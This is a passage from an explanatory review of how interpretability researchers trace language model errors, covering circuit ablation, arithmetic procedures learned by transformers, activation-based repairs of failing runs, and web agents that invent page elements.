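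The circuit did better because the ablation had removed conflicting information. Its duplicate token heads operate only at the giver's second mention, so the experimenters had cut off any signal that the recipient's name also occurs twice. The isolated circuit could only suppress the giver, which is always correct. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names. When Nainani and colleagues restored ten connections that carry information from the recipient's second mention, the circuit's lead dropped to 1.62. The ablation had therefore created the clean "suppress the giver" signal, and the full model had never computed one for something else to outweigh.

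This particular effect can't occur on ordinary sentences, where the recipient appears once. The general problem can, because the heads that remain in a circuit receive altered inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion. They compared pairs of equally large circuits. For circuits from four automated methods on tasks in pretrained language models, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed less often with the model on new inputs in 13% to 24% of pairs under resampling. The average loss from choosing the worse circuit was only one or two percentage points, but it could be far larger when the replacement values were zeros.

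To test whether altered inputs were responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 of these reversals and restored some of the original signals to both circuits. In 96 cases they found a set of signals that, when restored, made the better circuit score as more faithful, both on the inputs used in the search and on new ones. They tried up to 50 sets per pair of circuits, which made success easier, but in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. They judged which circuit was better by its agreement with the model under resampling, which is also a form of ablation, so their standard is not an independent check on which circuit describes the unaltered model.

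Ablation can also miss parts that the model uses. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the recipient's lead fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model to test whether the two responded alike. For some sets of heads, the resulting leads differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead.

Reproducing a model's errors also doesn't prove that a circuit is correct. On the harder science questions, Zhang and colleagues added a fixed bonus for each answer letter to the output of a circuit for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. On questions held back for testing, the circuit's agreement with the model on errors rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and agreement on right answers rose too. The improvement shows that the circuit's preferences among letters were off, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at a wrong answer.

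### Which kind of fault the evidence supports

The errors in the case study don't seem to come from missing steps, because the heads that the algorithm needs give the right name once the experimenter removes the rest of the model. On 120 of the 137 sentences, those heads can also produce the wrong name when they receive an altered signal. The model therefore seems to use its usual mechanism on these sentences rather than a separate one.

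If the algorithm's intermediate variable is the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, the evidence suggests that the model computes the wrong value, because the signal is different on the failing sentences and the name movers use it as usual. But the variable could equally be the order of the names, which the duplicate token and induction heads record earlier. Those heads may record the order correctly, and information about the object may then outweigh it inside the S-inhibition heads. In that case the model would compute the variable correctly and then override it, which would be evidence against the idea that a model errs only where it fails to compute the algorithm's variables. The route through the recipient's keys also looks more like an override than a wrong value, since it can change the answer without changing the signal about the giver.

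Ablation can't distinguish between these readings, because it shows what the heads do with altered inputs, not which values they held when the full model failed. An interchange intervention on the full model could distinguish them. The experimenter would save the activations that encode the order of the names when the model fails, then insert them while the model processes a sentence it normally gets right. If the model then chose the name that the inserted order implies, it had encoded the order correctly before it made the original mistake.

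## Arithmetic errors and the procedures models have learned

Addition is a better test case than indirect object identification. Nobody knows in advance which steps GPT-2 should take to identify an indirect object, so it is hard to tell whether a wrong answer departs from its method. For addition, the school method is exact, and researchers can compare a wrong answer with the right one digit by digit. They have also worked out the procedures that some models learned instead, and some of the wrong answers are what those procedures produce.

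### A rule that looks back two columns

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it can't use the school method, which starts with the units and carries to the left.

Instead, it works out each answer digit separately, using three facts:

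- the sum of the digits in that column, ignoring any tens;
- whether the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less;
- whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more.

The model adds 1 to the column's own sum if the next column reaches 10, or if the next column is exactly 9 and the one beyond it reaches 10. Three heads each supply one of the facts needed for this calculation. On questions without carries, ablating the head for the column's own sum raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez suggest that the feed-forward block stores the right digit for all 60 combinations of the three facts, but they didn't test this.

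The rule works if a carry passes through no more than one column that adds up to 9. In 555 + 446, it has to pass through two:

| Answer digit | Own column | Next column | Column after that | Carry added | Digit written | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 11 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 11 | none | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |

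The rule gives 0001 instead of 1001 because the thousands digit depends on the units digit, three columns away. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the model would do badly on such sums, and then confirmed it.

If every answer digit followed this rule, the model would get about 1.4% of random five-digit sums wrong. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports 99% accuracy, which roughly fits. However, the paper describes the older model as checking only the next column, and gives 0901 as the model's answer to 555 + 446. A model that did this would get about 17% of random sums wrong, so the original description seems better. Both descriptions explain why long carries fail, but they predict different wrong answers. Comparing the model's digits with these predictions would therefore test the descriptions better than counting errors.

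### What more accurate models changed

Quirke, Neo and Barez trained 46 models, nearly all with two or more layers, on addition, subtraction or both. Of these, 29 made fewer than 10 mistakes in a million questions. The addition procedure they found gives each column one of three labels: 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly doesn't, and "uncertain" if its digits add up to 9. An uncertain column takes the label of the column to its right. In 555 + 446, the units column is labelled 1 and the tens and hundreds are both uncertain, so the carry reaches the thousands and the answer is 1001.

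All 27 accurate models that could add contained the parts needed for this procedure. In four models that Quirke and colleagues studied more closely, swapping only the carry that decides a digit changed that digit and no others.

They had also filled 60% of the training data with rare cases such as long carries. Adding hard examples alone sped up training but didn't lower the final loss. Giving a one-layer model more heads didn't lower it either. The smallest model that did much better had two layers with three heads each. So the older model's mistake probably came from the limits of what one layer could learn, rather than a shortage of examples.

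In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found a similar division of labour in small models, where the first layer mostly adds digits and the second handles carries. Kruthoff reports only suggestive evidence of this division in three language models with 7 billion parameters each, and Quirke and colleagues don't claim that their results transfer to large models.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

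A general-purpose language model may not have a single procedure for arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four such models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each raise the scores of certain answers.

Individual neurons, the units inside feed-forward blocks, implement the rules. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders, to particular digits, or to two equal operands. As an invented example, 27 + 64 might activate neurons for "between 85 and 95", "ends in 1" and "odd". No single one of these neurons identifies the answer, but all three raise the score of 91.

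To identify the rules, Nikankin and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation for every pair of operands. For neurons that promote answers directly, they also considered how much the neuron raised the right answer's score. They then compared the prompts on which a neuron was most effective with the prompts that a proposed rule covers, and counted a match if the overlap exceeded 60%. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. Some of the matches may be loose, because the list of possible rules was long and included many overlapping ranges.

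Disabling neurons provides better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29%, from an initial 95%, on prompts covered by that rule, and fell less on other prompts. They then used each prompt's operands and answer to predict which neurons the model would need. Disabling these neurons reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 of the predicted neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

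Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts that Llama answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the failures than to the successes, although the researchers had suspected that too few did. The neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on the failures. This is modest evidence, since the difference was small and the measure leaves out support for the wrong answer. A model can give the right answer its usual support and still get the problem wrong if another answer scores higher.

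It is unclear what partial implementation would mean here. If no activation stores a carry, the model never takes the carry step, so a failed swap of the carry doesn't show that the step went wrong on that input. The bag of heuristics could serve as the high-level algorithm, with each rule's contribution as a variable and the candidate with the highest total as the answer. A rule that stays inactive on an input it should cover would then be a missing step. But if the algorithm includes whatever each neuron contributes, the model implements it fully even when the answer is wrong.

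Nikankin and colleagues point out that the models they studied store numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, and that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

### Carries in larger models

The errors of some larger models look more like faults in column addition. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B, which reads digits separately, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and then converts it to a whole number. For a given column,

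Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

r₁ is the sum of the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum of the one after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the thousands digit of 555 + 446, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.011 = 1.001, so the carry is 1. An estimate only 0.002 too low would round down to 0. For 555 + 444, Φ is 0.999, and a slight overestimate would produce an incorrect carry of 1. Long carries are hard on this account too, because they put Φ very close to a whole number.

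In the model's last layer, activations changed smoothly with Φ, and those for wrong answers tended to lie between the clusters for neighbouring digits, which supports the idea of a continuous estimate. The claim that the carry was wrong on a particular run has weaker support, because Wen and colleagues inferred the carry from the model's answer. They assumed that the model had added the column correctly, which they checked separately, and so took a digit that was 1 too low to mean a lost carry. The "noise" in their account stands for whatever makes the estimate inaccurate, so the account predicts which sums are risky but not which of them the model will get wrong.

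*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mistakes by leading models of 2025, since superseded, in adding two numbers of up to 100 digits. Many errors were "close carries", in which the model carried from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. Others were misalignments, in which the model shifted one number sideways before adding. For example, shifting 555,555 one place to the left and adding 123,456 gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. The two types accounted for 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

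A model that misaligns the digits of two numbers can still add the misaligned numbers correctly. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits. Bie and colleagues had only the answers, so they could show that the errors were consistent with these faults but not that the faults occurred inside the model.

The pattern also doesn't extend to all arithmetic. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested small models on 16,991 multiplications and found that the errors didn't fit the account based on noisy carries. In small Qwen models, wrong digits near the right-hand end usually had the same parity as the correct digits. Errors of 1 became more common further left.

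### Adding months in base 10

Researchers have also found evidence of structured procedures inside larger models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as helices and add them by a method like turning the hands of a clock.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The paper finds that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle and might have been expected to move six places around it.

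Distributed alignment search, fitted to prompts that the model answered correctly, located the starting item, the number to be added and the result. The starting item and the number were clearest just before the feed-forward block in layer 18, and the result appeared just after it. The first three columns of figures give interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs of prompts.

| Task | Starting item | Number added | Result | Accuracy without wrapping around | Accuracy with wrapping around |
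|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% | 97.2% | does not apply |

The model's mistakes are evidence about its method. It was always right when the answer fell in the same year, but its accuracy dropped to 55% when the count passed December. This makes sense if the model first computes a sum above 12 and then has to convert it. If it counted around a circle of months instead, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January.

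Swaps between tasks tested this more directly. Copying the result from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". Such swaps worked at least 40% of the time on all three cyclic tasks. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without a swap. Copying the result from a question about months into an addition prompt produced the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. A parasite feature is a less likely explanation here than in a test within one task, because nobody had trained the alignments to turn months into sums.

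Feucht and colleagues also made these swaps from months questions that the model had answered incorrectly, a kind of test that the indirect object studies lacked. One such question was "twenty months after October", for which the sum is 30. The addition prompt produced the correct sum in 63% of these swaps. This is close to the rate for all the months questions, so there is no sign that the model adds less accurately when its final answer is wrong. Many of these errors must arise later, when the model converts the sum to a month.

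The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer 18 block. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the block cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. One pair distinguishes odd sums from even ones, and disabling it shifted probability towards neighbouring answers. Nikankin and colleagues would call such a neuron a heuristic for remainders. The two accounts may therefore describe similar neurons at different levels, theirs as separate rules and the other as parts of a single addition step.

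The evidence is weakest for weekdays. Feucht and colleagues had to number Monday as 5 to make sense of the swaps, and in another experiment they got the most consistent results by numbering Saturday as 0. They acknowledge that this is messy. Choosing the numbering after seeing the results also makes a good match easier to find.

### Computing a sum without checking it

A model can also compute the right value and not use it. In *The Validation Gap* (2025), Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues gave four small language models short word problems with worked solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. All four could complete the sums themselves with 100% accuracy.

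The models often detected a mistake when the solution contradicted itself, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." They did much worse when the wrong number appeared in both the equation and the conclusion. Qwen-2.5-1.5B correctly classified both the flawed solution and its correct counterpart in 12.39% of such pairs, compared with about 60% when the error appeared in only one place.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to what they call consistency heads, which attend strongly from a digit in the final answer to the matching digit in the equation. When they replaced the activations of six of these heads on a repeated error with activations from a prompt whose numbers disagreed, the model detected far more of the repeated errors. Replacing the activations of six other heads didn't have this effect.

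The correct sum doesn't help because the model makes the comparison in its middle layers, while a probe could recover the sum only from later ones. When the researchers copied activations from layer 22 into layer 1, accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. The copied activations may contain more than the sum, but the result shows that the model can use information it normally computes too late.

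### How the reference algorithm decides the label

Most of these errors count as failures under one algorithm and as successes under another:

| Error | Compared with the textbook method | Compared with the learned procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The one-layer model loses a long carry | Wrong value for the carry | Realized: the rule looks back only two columns |
| A model shifts a number before adding | Wrong value for the column sums | Possibly realized, on shifted numbers |
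| Llama names the wrong month | Correct sum, wrong conversion | Sum realized, conversion unknown |
| A small model accepts "5 + 8 = 16" twice | Correct sum formed too late to use | Realized: the two stated numbers agree |

The lost carry and the repeated error are the clearest cases of a model implementing a procedure that gives a wrong answer. In both, researchers first described the procedure, then used it to predict failures, and then observed those failures. This order matters because, as Kripke's argument implies, anyone can invent a procedure that fits a list of known mistakes. These errors are also easier to predict from the learned procedure than from the textbook one, because comparing the model with the textbook procedure reveals that a step is missing but not on which inputs the model will omit it.

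The bag of heuristics hasn't passed a test like this. Its rules predict which neurons matter for a prompt, but the comparison of right and wrong answers showed only a difference in average support. A stronger test would use the measured contributions to predict the specific wrong number a model gives for a new sum.

The interpretation of the errors about months depends less on which algorithm is chosen as the reference. Any algorithm that adds first and converts afterwards has the sum as an intermediate variable, and Llama often computes that sum correctly before giving a wrong answer. GPT-2, by contrast, always added three numbers correctly but did not consistently match any of the proposed partial sums. To predict Llama's errors about months, researchers would need to examine the conversion step, which Feucht and colleagues do not analyse.

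## Repairing failing runs from the inside

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama often adds correctly but then outputs the wrong month. If a network has the right value and something else outweighs it, an experimenter should be able to restore the right answer without supplying new information, either by strengthening the parts that promote that answer or by weakening the parts that oppose it. Several studies have tried this on failing runs.

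Because the residual stream is a sum, each attention head and feed-forward block makes a roughly separate contribution to the final token scores. Let s be the amount by which a chosen group of heads raises the right token above a wrong one, and r the contribution of everything else. If the experimenter multiplies the heads' output by α, the right token's lead becomes

m = αs + r,

ignoring the heads' influence on later layers. With s = 4 and r = −5, the unaltered model has a lead of −1 and answers wrongly. With α = 1.5, the lead is 6 − 5 = 1, and the right answer returns. The heads favoured the right token all along, which suggests an overridden step.

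But this repair works for any group of heads with a positive s, whatever makes s positive. For example, a head that favours the same token on every input has a positive s whenever that token is the right answer. A repair is therefore weak evidence unless the model still gets inputs with other answers right after the same change.

### Reliable heads for closing parentheses

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, applied this method to a simple coding task. The model has to complete a line of Python such as `print(str(str(231`, which needs three closing parentheses. The models have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the answer is always a single token. Seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, were almost always right when the answer was one or two parentheses, but many failed on three or four.

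| Model | Accuracy, three parentheses | Accuracy, four parentheses | "Sound" heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 1 of 144 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 2 of 384 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 4 of 720 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 4 of 1,200 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% | 2 of 1,024 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% | 7 of 1,024 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% | 4 of 1,024 |

To score a component, Rai and colleagues took its output at the last token of the prompt and converted it alone into token scores. They counted the component as correct if the right token scored at least as high as the other three. This measures only the component's direct effect on the answer, so a head gets no credit for passing useful information to later heads.

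They call a component's mechanism "sound" if the component is at least 70% accurate for more than one number of parentheses. Less reliable components, which often promote wrong tokens, have "faulty" mechanisms. Requiring more than one number matters because a head that always favours four parentheses is 100% accurate whenever four is the answer.

One head in layer 30 of CodeLlama was almost always right for all four numbers, while the full model averaged 96%. The head attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. Most other components were much less selective. Rai and colleagues found that many raise the scores of right and wrong tokens together, and that the model depends on the right token getting a slightly larger boost.

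Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by how many of the four parenthesis counts they handled accurately, then by how reliably they promoted the right token and only that token. They multiplied the output of the top-ranked heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2, using the same heads for every input. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening five heads raised accuracy on three parentheses from 0% to 100%, and strengthening ten raised accuracy on four from 0% to about 100%. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% accuracy on all four counts, except that GPT-2 Small still failed on four parentheses, which they couldn't explain.

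The models still closed one or two parentheses correctly after the change, so the change didn't simply make them favour longer tokens. It also did little harm to general coding ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, strengthening 20 heads changed CodeLlama's score from 30.5% to 29.9% and Pythia's from 10.4% to 11.0%, a difference of one problem each. Llama 2's score rose from 11.6% to 17.1%. Strengthening up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

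The gains in arithmetic were smaller. Rai and colleagues strengthened 30 heads in each of three models, on problems with numbers up to 500.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.5% → 17.5% | 19.7% → 23.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25.4% → 31.7% | 0% → 2.5% | 14.4% → 34.7% | 19.9% → 34.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.3% → 84.3% | 87.9% → 88.0% | 74.1% → 80.1% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

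GPT-2 XL never added correctly, before or after the change. It may lack the ability to add, in which case the experimenters had nothing to strengthen.

### Did faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones?

Rai and colleagues conclude that the models have sound mechanisms but fail because faulty ones overshadow them. In their strongest example, CodeLlama's best head favours the right token on almost all the four-parenthesis inputs, yet the model gets 13% of them wrong.

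GPT-2 Medium fits the conclusion less well. Only two of its heads are sound, and neither is accurate when the answer is four parentheses. A third head is accurate only for four, so it may favour that token whatever the input. Yet strengthening ten or more heads raised accuracy on four from 0% to about 100%. Most of those heads aren't sound, so the repair must depend on a combination of individually unreliable heads, not just on restoring the influence of sound ones.

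The definition is also based on accuracy, not a causal match to an algorithm. The obvious algorithm counts the open parentheses and outputs a token for that number, so its intermediate variable is the count. Rai and colleagues didn't test for the count by swapping it between inputs. In their prompts, each additional parenthesis comes with another "str", so a head that counted function names would look just as sound.

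Prompts with the same answer differ only in the number being printed, so to reach 100%, Rai and colleagues needed settings that worked for four patterns of text. They could choose how many heads to strengthen and by how much. Such a search might combine existing parts into a new rule, which would add an ability rather than reveal one the model already had. They acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated how well their method works.

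Their comparison with a standard method of finding circuits also shows that whether strengthening a head helps is a poor guide to whether the unaltered model depends on it. In Pythia, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%. In GPT-2 Medium, accuracy after a successful repair fell from about 100% to 4% when they also strengthened five heads that the circuit method had identified as important at earlier tokens.

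### Switching off the interference

If faulty components cause an error, removing them should restore the right answer without strengthening any others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* on problems that take many steps, such as multiplying long numbers or tracking the effect of up to 50 actions. They found the first wrong token in each failed solution, then set the output of attention heads to zero, one head at a time.

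In the task they studied most closely, switching off any one of four heads in Qwen2.5-7B raised the average probability of the right token by about 60 percentage points. Tests on new examples suggested that this mostly preserved already correct predictions. Zhang and colleagues saw the reverse in the indirect object circuit, where restoring omitted heads brought back the model's errors.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the repaired runs worked like naturally successful ones. They identified the 15 heads that mattered most to the right token in each kind of run, and 14 of the 15 were the same. This overlap is better evidence than a restored answer alone because it shows that the repaired model depends on its usual parts.

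This still doesn't establish that the model computed the right value and then overrode it. Three of the four heads are in the first layer, so removing one changes the input to everything that follows. The model may have formed a wrong value in the failing run and the right one only after the removal. However, two heads that help write the answer already favoured the right token in failing runs, ranking it about fourth on average among all possible tokens. But any name in the problem might rank fairly high, and the usual mistake in this task was to recall the wrong name.

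Li and colleagues then automated the repair, using one program to flag uncertain tokens and another to choose which heads to switch off. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over seven tasks rose from 41.7% to 48.5%, or to 61.3% when they supplied the exact location of each error. Llama 3 8B solved none of the long multiplications, and the repair didn't help even when they supplied the locations. Those failures may come from a missing step, or from interference that switching off single heads can't remove.

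*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) also attributes models' errors in counting the letters in a word to interference. It reports that early and middle layers encode information about the right count, and that a few late components lower the right answer's score. But the models were right only about as often as they would have been by guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1". The experiments that replaced activations used only pairs of prompts where the model already favoured the right answer on one prompt. They show which components lower the right answer's score, but not that a failing run had counted correctly.

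### Repairs that break right answers

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied solutions that go wrong at a single sign. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus instead of a plus while calculating a determinant, did everything else correctly and answered 323 instead of 83. The researchers took five models and replayed such solutions in them up to the wrong sign. They then edited the activations in late layers by subtracting a direction that favours a minus.

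On integration problems, this changed 21 of 26 wrong minus signs in Llama 3.3 70B to plus signs. Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 signs across all models and tasks. By the usual standards, the repair is successful and specific.

However, the same subtraction also changed all 24 correct minus signs tested on Llama's integration problems. On determinants, it changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction controls whether the model writes a minus, but doesn't distinguish wrong minuses from right ones. The repair works because removing a wrong minus corrects the sign, which doesn't suggest that the model had worked out the correct sign.

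Agarwal and colleagues also replaced activations in failing runs with averages from correct runs, which repaired almost nothing. The reverse replacement could break many correct answers, including 79 of 107 in Mistral-Small.

Failed repairs are also hard to interpret, because a model that resists one repair may still be able to answer correctly. In Phi-4, subtracting the minus direction changed only 6 of 173 wrong minus signs on determinants and 4 of 108 on integration problems. The sign also emerges in late layers in Phi-4, but about 15 layers contribute to it, and the wrong sign usually has a very large lead.

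### Transplants between combined skills

An experimenter can also give a failing run activations from a run that works, instead of adjusting the ones it already has. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests this on language models with skills learned separately. Each skill is a block of 20 trained vectors placed before the input, and the model's weights stay fixed. One skill shifts a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328.

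Nearly all the skills worked well alone. With two blocks before the same input, average accuracy on the digit tasks was between 0.9% and 6.4%, depending on the model. When a model applied one skill, wrote out the result and applied the other skill in a second run, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. The models could therefore perform both operations but couldn't combine them in one run.

The researchers performed the transplants on cells, their term for an ordered pair of skills from one round of training. They chose cells in which the effect of the first skill had disappeared. At one layer, they replaced the residual stream at the input digits, the equals sign or both, using values from a run in which the first skill still worked, alone or beside a compatible partner.

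In the three smaller models, this raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cells. In 18 of those 19, it also did clearly better than a transplant from a run with the wrong skill. The 10-point threshold is low, since a cell could meet it and still fail most of the time.

The transplants may also have supplied more than the missing step. In 12 of the 19 successful cells, the source run paired the first skill with another operation, and its answer determined the answer to the combined task. In some cases, one answer was the other with every digit replaced by its complement. In the other seven cells, the source run performed only the first skill's operation, so those cells are better evidence that the failing run lacked that operation's result and could have used it.

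The best place for a transplant varied from cell to cell. When the researchers fixed one place per model, the transplant did better than every control in only 7 of 39 cells. This count uses the score of the first correct digit rather than the accuracy of the whole answer, so the two results don't show a drop from 19 successes to 7.

Other tests also failed to find the cause. The researchers identified the coordinates from which a probe could read the first skill's effect and replaced them with averages. The skill's accuracy when used alone did not change in any of the 32 cells tested. Preventing the model from attending to the second skill in early layers did not restore the combination in any of 22 cells.

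The researchers warn that a successful transplant does not show how the failure naturally arises. The model might never have formed the missing result, or it might have formed it somewhere else and failed to use it. Supplying a usable copy could repair either fault.

Retraining a skill to work in a combination, using eight training examples, raised median accuracy on the combination to between 4% and 52%, depending on the model. But the retrained skill's median accuracy when used alone fell to between 1% and 23%.

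### Pathways that only an intervention activates

A repair can work through a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary runs, like the dormant activation in Makelov and colleagues' copying network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such a part a hidden pathway. Doubling a head's output or transplanting activations can produce combinations of activations that no real input would, and these may activate a hidden pathway.

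Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how serious this can be by planting hidden pathways in pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but Liu knew which interventions depended on them. In one set of experiments on a gender task, distributed alignment search found swaps that gave the expected answer, but between 81% and 100% of these successes worked mainly through planted pathways. The search optimizes for the target answer, so it tends to find any route that produces it.

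Liu planted these pathways deliberately, so the percentages don't measure how common natural ones are. But the results show that an experimenter can search for a repair that works, find one, and still be wrong about how the model normally gets its answers. This risk is probably lower for a repair that only switches off a head, because there is less to optimize, but removing a head can also produce unfamiliar activations.

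### Web agents that invent page elements

The experiments so far concern a single answer or a single token in a solution. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tries the same methods on an agent, a language model that works through a task by taking a series of actions. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attempted tasks on live websites, such as finding a particular car for sale. At each step it received a description of the page, a list of the available actions and an instruction to choose one of them.

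In 300 attempts of at most ten steps each, the model took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them weren't on the list. Many of these were attempts to use a search box or an "Explore" button that the page didn't have. The model seems to have picked a goal without finding a matching element on the page. That would be a missing step in a procedure that picks a goal, looks for a suitable action and copies it, but Aghzal and colleagues didn't test such a procedure as a causal model.

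A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the failures fairly well, distinguishing invented actions from valid ones with an AUC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Steering the activations along a direction from a similar probe, at the point where the model begins to specify the element, corrected 85% of invented actions and made 7% of valid ones invalid. At those rates, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. An action counted as corrected if the new one was on the list, whether or not it helped with the task.

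When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of JSON, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The direction therefore reflects the format of the list as well as whatever leads the model to invent an element.

Attempts to trace the failures to particular components were less successful. The best combination of changes, strengthening all the attention heads in layer 22 and halving the output of three feed-forward blocks, corrected 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. Disrupting single components could make a valid action invalid, but it usually produced garbled text rather than a plausible element such as a search box, so it probably caused a different kind of failure from the invented actions.

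Longer tasks also make it hard to find a suitable run for comparison. In the indirect object task, an experimenter can change one name and keep everything else the same. A web agent's successful and failed steps usually come from different pages, with different histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs by removing the model's chosen action from the list of actions. The model then invented an action only 38% of the time, and the two runs diverged after one step.

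The model also got its information from different places at different steps. Corrupting the list of actions changed the model's choice when the chosen element appeared only in the list. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element and could recover its name from its record of earlier actions. A circuit that describes how the agent reads the list would not explain those steps.

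Aghzal and colleagues expect similar difficulties with robots, coding agents and agents that call other software, based on published accounts of how those systems fail. But they tested only one fairly small model on one kind of error, and each intervention changed a single decision. A coding agent that misdiagnoses a bug may write a faulty fix many steps later, and repairing the activations at that step might not help if the misdiagnosis is still in the text the agent is working from.
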